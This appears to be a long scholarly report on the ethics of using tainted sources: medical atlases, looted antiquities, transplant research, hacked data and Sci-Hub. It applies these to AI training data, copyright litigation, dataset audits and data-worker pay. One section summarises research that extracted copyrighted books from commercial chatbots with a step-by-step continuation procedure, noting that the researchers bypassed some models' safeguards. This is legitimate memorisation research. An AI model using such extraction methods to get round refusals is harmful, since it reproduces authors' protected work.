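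Neither survey shows that the conditions make it right to use the atlas. Both put the conditions to people who had just admitted to doubts, which invites them to change their minds, and a surgeon who relies on the atlas helped produce the first survey. It is also unclear whether surgeons need the atlas. Mackinnon told the BBC that nothing else "even begins to compare", but the BBC's *Eduard Pernkopf* also quotes the Royal College of Surgeons as saying that nobody in the UK uses it except as a historical document in libraries. British surgeons evidently operate without it, though perhaps some of their patients would do better if they used it.

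### Antiquities without papers

Looting an ancient site destroys the evidence of where each object lay and what lay beside it. If a scholar then publishes a study of a looted object, a dealer can cite the scholar's opinion that it is genuine and important, which may raise its price and encourage more looting.

In 1970 UNESCO adopted a convention against the illicit trade in cultural property. Gerstenblith (2013), in *The meaning of 1970 for the acquisition of archaeological objects*, explains the standard that many museums and professional associations took from it. An object should have left its country of origin before 1970, with documents to prove it, or have left legally afterwards. Buyers after that date could not say they hadn't been warned, so the standard is aimed at the present market more than at past wrongs. It doesn't imply that earlier looting was acceptable.

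Scholarly societies adopted slightly later cutoff dates for publication. Under the Archaeological Institute of America's *AIA Policy on the Presentation and Publication of Undocumented Antiquities*, its journals and meetings may not be the first to present an object that a collection acquired after 30 December 1973, unless someone can document it before that date or show that it was legally exported. The policy exempts work that emphasises what looting has destroyed. The American Society of Overseas Research (ASOR) binds its members to a *Policy on Professional Conduct* (2015) that uses 24 April 1972, the day the convention took effect. The Society of Biblical Literature's *SBL Policy on Scholarly Presentation and Publication of Ancient Artifacts* (2016) endorses ASOR's guidelines.

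The American Journal of Archaeology went further in 2020. Its editor, Carter (2020), wrote that even a brief mention gives an undocumented object some appearance of legitimacy, so authors may no longer even cite one that lacks a proper first publication elsewhere. If it has one, they may discuss it but must mark it "[unprov.]", for unprovenanced. Authors can therefore still discuss an undocumented object if a less strict journal publishes it first. Carter gives no figures on whether the policy has reduced looting. The policy keeps her journal from authenticating a dealer's stock, but it may protect the journal's integrity more than it protects archaeological sites.

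ASOR makes an exception for tablets in cuneiform, the wedge-shaped script of ancient Mesopotamia. It reasons that looters have taken them from Iraq and Syria on a massive scale, that experts can authenticate them fairly easily, and that the text is informative even if nobody knows where the tablet was found. The author has to state prominently that the findspot is unknown, and the owner has to promise in writing to return the tablet to its country of origin or, if that isn't feasible, to give up title to it. *A look at ASOR/SBL provenance policy* (2016) favors tighter rules and finds it strange to call this exception limited. Massive looting is an odd reason to relax a rule against rewarding looters. The promise of return is a much better reason, because it makes publication a way to get the tablet back.

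Others think the rules cause too much knowledge to be lost. The Biblical Archaeology Society's *Proposal to Amend ASOR's Policy on Preservation and Protection of Archaeological Resources* would have allowed the purchase of exceptional objects, such as the Dead Sea Scrolls, in order to study, publish and exhibit them. It warned that such objects might otherwise disappear for good, and said they "should be rescued and, as it were, ransomed". The comparison with ransom is apt, because buying a looted object recovers it but also pays the looters.

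UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute in Rome that works on private law, has made a more modest proposal. Its *Creation of a new Guideline on the scientific publication* (2025) describes a statuette that Isabelle Tassignon identified as the only known image of Wahballat, son of Queen Zenobia of Palmyra. She traced its owners back to a 2009 sale at Christie's, but the auction house would not name the Iranian dealer whose heirs had sold it. A conference then left her paper out of its proceedings. The draft guideline would let scholars publish such objects if they state the gaps in the ownership history and give a contact for anyone who can fill them. Publication might bring forward the missing evidence, whereas a ban keeps the object obscure. But incomplete records cannot distinguish a looted object from an honestly owned one whose papers were lost, so the guideline would also let scholars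 publish some looted objects.

### Transplants without named donors

For years Chinese hospitals transplanted organs from executed prisoners, who could not freely consent. International professional standards bar journals from publishing research that uses such organs. In 2019 the bioethicist Wendy Rogers and her colleagues checked whether journals had complied. They found 445 English-language papers, from 2000 to 2017, covering 85,477 transplants of hearts, livers or lungs to people in mainland China. In 92.5% of the papers, the researchers did not report whether the organs came from executed prisoners, and in 99% they did not report that the donors had consented. Yet in 73% they reported approval from an ethics committee.

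An omission in a paper doesn't prove that any particular donor was a prisoner. Stronger evidence comes from 19 papers stating that no organs came from prisoners but including 2,688 transplants from before 2010, when China had no volunteer donor programme. The audit team called on journals to retract all the papers while investigating each one.

Journals responded quickly at first. Retraction Watch's *Journals have retracted or flagged more than 40 papers from China* counted 30 retractions and 13 expressions of concern, which are editors' warnings about doubtful papers. Retractions then almost stopped, even though nearly every editor accepted the rule behind them in principle. By October 2025 journals had retracted only 44 of the 445 papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Despite new retractions, suspect organ transplant papers remain in the literature* (2025). Thirteen of those retractions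 came in 2025. Rogers thought the increase might be due to a volunteer who had written to every journal on the list. Her own team had not followed up with the journals after publishing its call.

The retraction notices show that authors had to prove donors had consented. *Retraction* (2019), in PLOS ONE, concerns a paper on cancers after liver transplants. The paper's authors said all the organs had been given voluntarily, but supplied neither consent forms nor ethics approval. The journal retracted the paper without establishing where the organs had come from. Another notice, *RETRACTION*, concerns liver transplants between 2002 and 2007, before any voluntary donation programme existed. The journal's editors also found duplicated graphs in the paper. In July 2026 a transplant journal retracted a 2015 article because neither its authors nor their institution would document the donors, although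 Chinese policy had allowed the use of prisoners' organs at the time.

A retracted paper usually stays available with a warning on it, so living patients can still benefit from any useful findings. Even if retraction does nothing for the dead, there is a stronger reason to act, because the abuse may not be over. Chinese officials announced a change to voluntary hospital donors from January 2015, but *Analysis of official deceased organ donation data*, by Robertson, Hinde and Lavee, gives reason to distrust the official figures. Sharif (2021), in *Why journals should stop publishing transplantation research from China*, wants journals to refuse such work until China shows that the allegations are false. That would also shut out honest surgeons who can document every donor, an injustice a journal can avoid by asking each author for the documents.

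### Hacked and leaked data

When hackers post a stolen database online, researchers can download it like anyone else. Computer scientists have learned from leaked passwords how people choose them, which people may not admit in a questionnaire. Tax evaders don't volunteer information about their evasion, so the economists Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman matched leaked banking records to Scandinavian tax data. In *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (2019), they estimated that the richest 0.01% of households evaded about a quarter of the taxes they owed.

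Researchers who use leaked data can do new harm if they add something to it, for example by linking a leaked account to a person's employer. The usual defence, that the data are already public and one more reader does no harm, fails in such cases, though it is plausible for a list of passwords without names. In *The Ethics of Using Hacked Data* (2016), Poor and Davidson describe how they were collecting public information from the crowdfunding site Patreon when hackers released its whole database, including private messages. They were tempted to use the database but decided not to, partly because the site's users had never agreed to make the private material public.

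Researchers have no settled rule for using data obtained illicitly. *Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin* (Thomas, Pastrana and colleagues, 2017) reviewed more than 20 peer-reviewed papers and found that researchers dealt with the ethics inconsistently and sometimes not at all. Few of the papers recorded explicit approval from an ethics board, and many researchers left out good reasons in favour of their own work. *Ethical requirements for responsible research with hacked data* (Ienca and Vayena, 2021) would allow such research only under strict conditions, including that the data are not available by legitimate means, that the expected benefits outweigh the risks, and that an ethics board has reviewed the project. These conditions resemble Moe's, with more attention to living people whom the researcher could hurt.

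### Scholars and Sci-Hub

With Sci-Hub, scholars themselves take things without permission. Alexandra Elbakyan, then a student in Kazakhstan, founded this shadow library of research papers in 2011. In *Who's downloading pirated papers? Everyone* (2016), Bohannon analysed six months of its server records and counted 28 million downloads. About a quarter of the requests came from the OECD's 34 mostly wealthy member countries, and some of the heaviest use was around American and European universities, where many people had legal access. In *Sci-Hub provides access to nearly all scholarly literature* (2018), Himmelstein and colleagues found that the site held 85% of the articles published in subscription journals.

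Users of Sci-Hub argue that a doctor in a poor country should not have to pay $30 to read one article, and that publishers charge for work that authors, and usually referees, did without pay. Publishers answer that Sci-Hub breaks copyright and obtains papers with other people's university passwords, and that subscriptions also support learned societies. Elsevier won $15 million in damages from Sci-Hub and similar sites in a New York court in 2017, but Sci-Hub stayed online. In a poll of nearly 11,000 readers by the magazine Science, reported by Travis in *Survey: Most give thumbs-up to pirated papers* (2016), 88% saw nothing wrong with downloading pirated papers. Respondents chose to take part, so the figure probably overstates support among scholars in general. About half of the users said they had no other access, 23% objected to publishers' profits, and 17% found Sci-Hub convenient.

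The people who gave convenience as their reason have the weakest excuse. They could have used the library's subscription, looked for a free version or written to the author.

Some AI companies also took training data from shadow libraries. A historian who condemns them but downloads articles from Sci-Hub can hardly say that using pirated text is always wrong. She also cannot say that it is wrong only on a large scale, because scholars together have downloaded tens of millions of papers.

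The historian has a better reply, which is that piracy affects scholars and novelists differently. Scholars lose no income when their articles are pirated and may gain a citation, but novelists live on their sales. She can therefore consistently defend Sci-Hub and object when a company takes pirated novels. But she must also accept that she has little complaint if a company takes her own articles from Sci-Hub, except perhaps about credit, and that she should not download a recent trade book from Library Genesis if its author depends on royalties.

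She might add that she only reads the papers, while the company uses them to build a product it sells. But this difference, too, matters most to novelists, because the product may compete with them.

Even if she has no good reply, the company may still have done wrong, and she may have too. The consistency argument can show that she must give up one of her opinions, but not which one.

### Which of the reasons apply to language models

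Surgeons' use of pictures of murdered people does not show that historians may use a model whose makers copied books and underpaid workers, even though the makers' wrongs are far less serious. Surgeons who accept the atlas rely on the facts that it is out of print, that nobody kills people to supply new plates, and that Mackinnon had a patient on the table. They would be unlikely to pay for a subscription to the atlas if its publisher were still getting bodies from executions.

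In most of these disputes, it has mattered whether the wrong is continuing. The Dachau experiments ended in the 1940s, but looters still dig and Chinese hospitals may still be using prisoners' organs. A company has stopped copying text for a finished language model, but it may be collecting text for the next one, and any underpayment of its raters is ongoing. This makes a commercial model more like the antiquities trade than like an old dataset. One difference favours the model, since copying a novel leaves the book available to others, while looting ruins a site for everyone.

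Archaeologists worry even more about whether use rewards the wrongdoer, because publishing a tablet can make its owner richer, while citing the Dachau data pays nobody. One historian's $60 subscription also pays the AI company, but it matters far less than an expert's article that may settle what a tablet is worth. Her published opinion of the model is more like that article, because other scholars may choose a tool based on it. If archaeologists are right to be careful about lending their authority to a dealer's goods, scholars who test and recommend AI models should take the same care.

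In the case of the atlas, people eventually asked a rabbi what the victims would have wanted, because the victims were dead. Authors and data workers are mostly alive and can speak for themselves, so scholars have less excuse for guessing. But these groups disagree. Some novelists print notices refusing AI training, some scholars would be glad to have a model learn from their work, and data workers may want better pay more than they want customers to leave. One protocol could not represent all of these people, and a scholar who cites only the group that agrees with her hasn't properly consulted them.

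Moe, the surgeons, and Ienca and Vayena all permit use only when there is no substitute. Mackinnon had tried everything else and had to decide within minutes. The historian has months and several other ways to get the letters read, so her need is modest by comparison. But while a surgeon who opens an ordinary atlas avoids the drawings of Pernkopf's victims altogether, a historian who switches to another model may find that its developer used the same books. Only human readers or a model with documented training data would be a clean substitute, and such a model may be much worse at reading Yiddish handwriting.

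Open acknowledgement is the condition that scholars accept most readily, perhaps because it takes little effort. Three quarters of the hesitant surgeons accepted a set of conditions in which acknowledgement played a large part. It tells readers where the material came from and helps keep a wrong from being forgotten, as the wrong at Dachau was when scientists cited the figures without comment. A scholar who uses an AI model can name the program and the date, but she usually can't say whose work it was trained on, because the company keeps that secret. The most she could honestly add is a note like UNIDROIT's, saying that the origin of the training data is unknown.

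Some editors of transplant journals went further than requiring such a note and retracted papers whose authors could not document their donors. An equally strict rule for AI would exclude work done with almost any leading model and punish scholars for lacking records that only the developer has. Demanding the records from the developer would make more sense. ASOR similarly lets a scholar publish a tablet only after its owner has promised to return it. A developer can't return a novel that its model has already been trained on, but before signing a licence, a university could ask for a list of sources and for payment to the authors who want it.

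## What audits, extraction tests and court records show about training data

A university that demanded a list of sources would have trouble checking it, because the makers of the leading commercial models keep their training data secret. Most of what outsiders know comes from lawsuits, in which judges can order a company to hand over its records. Researchers have learned more by studying the public datasets that developers use and testing which books a model can reproduce.

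### What the companies downloaded

The fullest record concerns Anthropic, which three writers sued in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. According to Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling, the company downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, mostly from Library Genesis (LibGen) and a similar site, Pirate Library Mirror. It later also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic put both the pirated and the scanned copies in a central library, which it meant to keep indefinitely, and picked texts from it for training.

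Judge Vince Chhabria's ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta* describes how Meta first tried to license books and discussed spending up to $100 million. The talks went badly, employees took the matter to Mark Zuckerberg, and Meta then trained on books from LibGen.

Less is public about OpenAI. In November 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered the company's in-house lawyers to share internal messages about deleted training datasets, Law360 reported. CCIA, a trade association of technology firms, filed a brief supporting OpenAI, but its *AI and Copyrights* (2026) says it is clear that the company trained on the plaintiffs' books and news articles without permission.

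Most of these documents are several years old, and they seldom link a particular book to a particular product. They also reveal very little about Google, whose Gemini the historian would probably use to read handwriting.

### Training on a book and keeping a pirated copy

American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on its market. The purpose counts for more if it is transformative, meaning that the copier makes something new instead of a replacement for the original.

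Alsup applied this test separately to each of Anthropic's acts. He held that training was fair use, because it was highly transformative and the authors had not complained that Claude gave users copies of their books. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, since each scan replaced a paper copy Anthropic had bought. But building a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use, and later training on some of them did not excuse it.

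Alsup objected to how Anthropic got its library, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) made clear at the time. Some reports confuse this with a limit on training. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) summarises the ruling as allowing companies to train on legally purchased books but not on illegal ones.

Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, overruled all 53 objections and gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to Pawlak's *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (2026). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that the settlement covered 482,460 works and that people claimed payment for 440,490 of them. After lawyers' fees and other expenses, about $3,127 remains for each work, which the author normally splits equally with the publisher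 if their contract is still in force. Bloomsbury, which has 14,087 titles on the list, can expect about $21 million.

The list is much shorter than the seven million downloads because many of those were duplicates and the settlement left out any book whose copyright nobody had registered in time with the US Copyright Office. One writer complained that a publisher had failed to register three of her books, so she would get nothing for them. A scholar in the same position had no say either, and the settlement did not cover journal articles.

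By early September there were several appeals, including one from an author who objected to the exclusion of unregistered books. A hundred authors and publishers who had opted out were suing separately. The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but not the models. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* points out that it also set no precedent, so other companies can still argue that what Anthropic did was lawful.

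### Does the model compete with the book?

Chhabria also ruled for the developer, Meta, in *Kadrey*, but he thought training would often be unlawful, because a model can flood the market with competing books even if it never repeats a sentence of the originals. The thirteen authors lost because they brought almost no evidence that this was happening to them. In a summary of the case, the law professor Contreras (2026) blames "poor lawyering." A separate claim, that Meta distributed pirated books to others while downloading them, was still awaiting trial in July 2026.

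The two judges therefore disagreed about competition, the harm that matters most to novelists. Alsup compared the novelists' complaint to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write will produce too many rival authors. Chhabria thought this was a bad comparison because a schoolchild can't produce countless books in a few minutes. Chhabria's reply is stronger, for the same reason that the illustrators' complaint was better than the weavers'.

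The first American appeals court to consider AI training also gave weight to the developer's competition with the original. Ross Intelligence built a search tool for lawyers using material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of court opinions written by editors at Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. According to the US District Court for the District of Delaware, a contractor sold Ross about 25,000 sets of questions and answers based on the headnotes. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the ruling against Ross. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves, who called the use "minimally transformative at best" because Ross was building a rival to Westlaw.

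Lawyers disagree about how far this ruling extends. Madigan (2026), who speaks for an alliance of copyright owners, expects its reasoning to reach language models in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the doctrine of merger, under which nobody can own a sentence if there are very few ways to express its idea. Ross's tool found passages in existing judicial opinions and didn't write anything, so the case is an imperfect guide to chatbots. But scholars write many things that resemble headnotes, such as the notes in an edition of letters. After this ruling, an editor whose notes were used to build a rival's research tool would have a better claim than a novelist whose book helped train a model to read handwriting.

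US courts have not yet settled whether AI training is fair use, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026). In the large group of cases against OpenAI, the court had not decided the question by early November. *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) counted 138 suits by 29 August and shows that two of three record companies had settled with the music generator Udio and one of three with its competitor Suno.

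### European rulings

European Union law relies less on judges' sense of fairness. Kochetkov (2025) explains in *Who Owns the Knowledge?* that a 2019 directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. One is for scientific research, and the other is open to anyone, including companies, unless the rights holder has opted out.

Courts have disagreed on whether a trained model is a copy of its training data. In November 2025 the High Court in London held, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, that an image generator was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because its weights did not store them. Getty had already dropped its claim about training, which had taken place outside the UK. A week later a Munich court found for GEMA, the German music rights society, after ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs in answer to simple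 requests. It held that both the answers and the memorised lyrics in the weights were infringing copies. OpenAI appealed. The difference between the rulings may come more from the evidence than from any disagreement about law, since the Munich judges were shown lyrics that the model could reproduce.

*Like Company v Google* is the first generative AI case before the EU's highest court. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news sites, sued over answers from Gemini. On 3 November 2026, Szpunar (2026) advised the court in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* not to answer the questions about training, though the judges need not follow his advice. His reasons included the lack of any evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Secrecy about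 training data can therefore defeat a claim before anyone considers its merits.

Szpunar still discussed training. He reasoned that it involves copying protected works, but saw no conflict with their normal exploitation and no unreasonable prejudice to their owners, which favours letting the mining exception cover it. But he thought that fetching news articles from the web to answer a chatbot user's question could infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances. Scholars can check this use more easily than training, because such chatbots usually link to the pages they fetched.

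### Tracing datasets and refusals

Lawsuits expose one company at a time, while auditors examine collections of web text that many developers use. They check where the text came from and what its owners have said about it.

The largest audit of this kind is *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues in the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group. It covers 14,000 web domains that supply three widely used collections, and uses archived copies of the sites to track changes in their terms of service and in robots.txt, the small file in which a site lists pages that crawlers should leave alone. In the year to April 2024, websites used robots.txt to close off about 5% of the text in C4, one of the three collections, and 28% of the text from C4's largest and best maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4 in some way.

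C4 dates from 2019, when hardly any site had a rule about AI, so most of the refusals came after the copying. The figures therefore show that site owners objected once they knew what was going on, not that developers ignored 45% of the web's owners. These later objections support the view that silence in 2019 was not consent. But site owners often didn't write the text on their sites, so their objections aren't necessarily the writers' own.

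Novelists can use the copyright page to refuse permission for AI training. *Don’t train your model on my novel* found such a refusal in 29 of 187 recent bestsellers and 13 of 77 new releases, or roughly one book in six. A crawler is unlikely to detect the refusal, and a pirated copy may not include the page. One notice in the sample invoked the opt-out in an EU directive, but the book was published in Britain, where the directive no longer applies.

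Licence labels on datasets are also unreliable. In an earlier audit of more than 1,800 datasets used to fine-tune models, the Data Provenance Initiative found that popular hosting sites listed no licence for over 70% of them, and that over half of the licences listed were wrong. A dataset marked as free to use may therefore have conditions set by its creator.

Anyone who has published can do a small audit of their own work. In March 2025 The Atlantic put online a search page for a LibGen catalogue of some 7.5 million books and 81 million research papers. A historian who finds her monograph there knows that pirates had it and that companies which copied LibGen probably had it too, but not whether any of those companies trained on it.

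### Getting a book back out of a model

A more direct approach is to test whether the model can reproduce the text. Researchers usually take 100 tokens from a book they suspect was in the training data, give the model the first 50, and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. An exact match is very unlikely to happen by chance, so it is strong evidence that the passage was in the training data.

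With an open-weight model, researchers can do better, because they can see the probability it gives to every token. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2025) used this to measure how much of a book each model could reproduce, counting a passage only if the model would produce it at least half the time. This is a demanding standard. If every token had the same probability $p$, the model would have to satisfy

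$$p^{50} \geq 0.5, \quad \text{so} \quad p \geq 0.986.$$

A model that gave each token a probability of 0.9 would reproduce the passage about once in 200 attempts. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B met the standard for 42% of the first Harry Potter book. Yet in *Kadrey*, nobody had got any Llama model to repeat more than about 50 words from the plaintiffs' books. Fame probably explains much of the difference, because people quote and copy Harry Potter all over the internet, and models memorise best the text that appears many times in their training data.

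Commercial companies hide the probabilities and train their products to refuse such requests. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of these products in August and September 2025. Their procedure had three steps:

1. They gave the model the first words of a book and asked it to continue word for word. They went on only if the reply contained an unbroken run of words covering at least 60% of the true continuation. For a continuation of 20 words, that means 12 in a row.
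2. They asked for more, again and again, until the model refused, reached the end or used up the budget for queries.
3. They compared everything it had produced with the real book, counting only long passages that matched almost exactly. The score is the share of the book that these passages cover.

For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the score was 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1, which stopped after the first chapter. The researchers had to bypass safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but not in Gemini or Grok. Claude also reproduced nearly all of another book still in copyright and two in the public domain.

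Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the companies by these numbers, since they used different settings for each model. They also chose mostly books that Llama was known to have memorised, and even so, most of their attempts on eleven books in copyright recovered 10% or less. Newer models have replaced all four and may reproduce more or less of these books. A model that reproduces a book could have learned it from a purchased copy, a pirated copy or thousands of quotations on fan sites, so these tests don't show where the company got the text.

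*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites work arguing that some tests overestimate memorisation because the opening words supplied in the prompt give away too much of the answer. The paper also mentions a finding that, among similar languages, models tend to memorise more from those with less text available. If that is true of Yiddish and its relatives, a rare Yiddish text might be more likely to be memorised than an equally rare German one.

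Memorisation can also introduce transcription errors that read smoothly. If a correspondent misquoted a well-known poem, a model that had memorised the poem might give the original line instead of what the correspondent wrote.

Failure to extract a text from a model does not show that the text was absent from its training data. A model can learn from a thesis that appeared once in that data and be unable to reproduce a sentence of it. Researchers have tried to detect such texts by checking whether a model assigns them unusually high probability, but Michael Duan and colleagues (2024) found that these methods did barely better than guessing in most settings. The doctoral student whose thesis went astray will probably never be able to tell by testing a commercial model whether it was trained on her work.

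### What publishers have sold

AI companies also pay for some of their academic text. In May 2024 Informa, which owns Taylor & Francis, announced that Microsoft would pay an initial $10 million for access to its material, with further payments until 2027. Informa later put its income from AI deals that year at over $75 million. Wiley reported $44 million from two such deals.

Many authors learned from the news that their publishers had licensed their work for AI training. Taylor & Francis authors complained that nobody had asked them or let them opt out, and the publisher replied that it would pay royalties under their contracts. Wiley did not let authors opt out either. Cambridge University Press asked its authors to agree before it licensed their books. Johns Hopkins University Press gave authors a deadline for opting out and told them to expect less than $100 per title from each licence.

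That is far below the $3,127 per work in the Anthropic settlement. The settlement was compensation for piracy, which ought to cost more than a licence, and $100 may be a fair price for the small contribution one monograph makes. But an author who was never asked might reasonably notice that she received more money from the settlement over her pirated book than from her publisher's sale of a licence.

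A licence means the AI company had the publisher's permission, but the author may not have agreed. A scholar choosing a tool usually can't find out whether the company had the publisher's permission, because publishers don't always name the buyer and the buyer doesn't say which model it trained on the material. Kochetkov wants scholars to have a right to refuse the use of their work in AI training, whatever the courts decide about fair use, but this would not help those who have already signed their rights over to a publisher.

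### Models built on permitted text

Several groups have tried to show that developers can build a useful model without taking text from people who object. The groups differ in what they count as permission.

The Common Pile project, described in a 2025 paper of that name by Nikhil Kandpal, Brian Lester and colleagues, is the strictest. The team collected eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including old books, government documents, research papers and computer code, and accepted only works in the public domain or under licences that let anyone reuse them for any purpose. They had to watch for works posted under open licences by people who had no right to grant them. They then trained two models called Comma, each with seven billion weights, which did about as well as the same-sized versions of Meta's first two Llama models. Those Llama models came out in 2023 and were already far behind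 the best commercial models when Comma appeared.

Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025, is much larger, with a 70-billion-weight version that was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. The developers left out websites whose robots.txt refused AI crawlers, and applied recent refusals to text collected years earlier. They also changed the training procedure so that the model would memorise less. In their tests, it came close to the best models with fully public training data and matched some well-known open-weight models on multilingual tasks. But the training data still includes work by people who neither agreed nor refused, so Apertus satisfies authors who want their refusals respected but not those who think developers must ask first.

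SHARE is a model meant for scholars in the humanities and social sciences. Gonçalves, de Jager and colleagues (2026) trained it on Wikipedia, out-of-copyright books and academic papers. They got a few of the papers by agreement with publishers and authors, but most came from open-access collections. Free access doesn't always include permission to reuse, so the claim that SHARE's training material was used with permission is weaker than the same claim about Comma's.

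A test of the SHARE models used 275 abstracts from early 2026. Each model had to choose between two words that both fit the grammar, such as "positive" and "negative". After a correction for how often each word occurs, the larger SHARE model chose correctly 79.6% of the time, against 81.8% for Microsoft's Phi-4, which has the same design but was trained on about a hundred times as much text. With so few questions, each score could easily be off by nearly five percentage points, so the test doesn't establish which model is better. The results suggest that, on a narrow task, well-chosen training text can largely make up for having much less of it. The smaller SHARE model scored 66.2%, below an older social science model with a small fraction of its weights.

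SHARE was only 15% of the way through its training at the time. Gonçalves and colleagues also avoided comparing it with models from the large commercial providers, because those models may have been used to write some of the abstracts, which would make the abstracts easier for them to predict. Their interface colours the words in a scholar's draft that are unlikely according to the model, and the scholar decides whether each is a mistake or a new idea. It doesn't generate any text. They wrote its code with help from Anthropic's Claude, which shows how hard it is to keep a research project entirely free of models with disputed training data.

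None of these tests includes a current commercial model, but the gap is certainly large for most tasks. These models were released to work with text, so the historian can't use them at all to read photographs of letters. She could use Apertus to help translate her transcripts once she had them.

### Looking up a particular tool

New laws require developers to disclose a little more about their training data. According to Kochetkov, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must publish a summary of their training content. The rule took effect in August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The official template lets them describe private datasets in general terms without naming the works in them. A California law has required a "high-level summary" since January 2026, but it doesn't give authors a right to refuse the use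 of their work or to be paid for it.

How much a scholar can learn therefore depends mainly on the kind of model she is considering:

| What she wants to know | Commercial model | Open-weight model with secret data | Model with public data, such as Comma |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kinds of text it learned from | In outline, if the company has published a summary | The same | In detail |
| Whether a given book was included | Only if the model recites it or a court record reveals it | The same, but she can test more thoroughly | Yes, by searching the data |
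| Whether the author agreed | Almost never | Almost never | She can check the licence, though some are false |

A training data summary that lists "books" or "licensed data from third parties" won't show a scholar whether a novelist refused permission or a publisher licensed a monograph without asking its author. If the company won't tell her university more, she can still record the model's name and version, so that anyone who reads the documents from a later lawsuit can work out what the model was trained on.

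## What investigations and measurements show about labour and environmental costs

AI companies are as secretive about the people who label data and rate answers as they are about the books they copied. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* reports that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to say which firms they hired for this work. Silva, working for the Dutch research group SOMO, used news reports, union statements and company documents to link those three companies, Microsoft and Nvidia to at least 30 suppliers. Nobody knows how many people do the work. GIZ (2026), Germany's development agency, refers to millions across the whole industry. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, guess that tens of thousands do it for the companies that build the leading models.

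### What data workers do

To train a model to read old letters, a developer might have some data workers photograph the pages and others annotate them, for instance by typing out what each one says. In other fields, annotation can be grim. Rojas (2025), in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, describes people who had to sort and label thousands of crime scene images so that a system could learn to write autopsy reports.

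Workers write and rank answers, test the model for errors before and after its release, and try to provoke it into saying something harmful. Some also do tasks that customers believe a machine is doing.

Researchers often count social media moderators as data workers, because the posts they leave up can become training data. But moderators mainly serve the social network, so evidence about their working conditions doesn't automatically apply to the workers behind a chatbot.

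### Kenya in 2021 and 2026

The best-known investigation is Perrigo's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023). OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing firm, to label text for a filter that would keep ChatGPT from producing abuse. The workers read descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder and torture. BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023) notes that the lowest paid took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax. OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also covered its offices and other costs.

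Perrigo saw payslips and contracts and interviewed four of the workers. This is good evidence of what a few dozen people earned in late 2021, but it can't show what anyone earns for work on a current model.

Sama also moderated Facebook posts until 2023. Doctors assessed 144 of the former moderators and found severe or extremely severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder in 81% of them, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*. These people were suing and had volunteered for the assessment, so the rate among all moderators may be lower. Even so, more than a hundred severe cases at one employer is alarming. More suits have followed, including one against Meta and Sama that Muthoni reports on in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. A court has yet to test the allegations in that suit.

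In February 2026, Sama's workers told two Swedish newspapers that they had been labelling footage from Meta's smart glasses, including people undressing and having sex. Meta ended its contract with Sama within two months, and Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) describes the redundancy notice that followed. The workers had six days' warning. Meta said that Sama did not meet its standards, while a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement called the decision retaliation. The timing is consistent with retaliation but doesn't prove it.

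### Surveys, testimony and ratings

Low pay is not confined to poor countries. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The median wage was $15 an hour, for a median of 29 paid hours a week, and a quarter of respondents relied on public assistance. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% received pay for waiting. Someone with the median wage and hours who also waits three unpaid hours really earns

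$$\frac{29 \times \$15}{29 + 3} \approx \$13.59 \text{ an hour},$$

and with eight hours of waiting the figure drops to $11.76.

The organisers tested the questions on union members and then circulated them on social media and through worker networks. People with grievances were probably more likely to answer, so the survey can't establish what share of all American data workers need public assistance. Research that a company pays for has the opposite bias. The National's *An Oxford Economics report* (2025) describes a study that Scale AI, one of the largest suppliers, commissioned while lawyers were accusing it of mistreating workers. Scale said the results confirmed that its contributors were skilled and dedicated, but that doesn't address the accusation of mistreatment.

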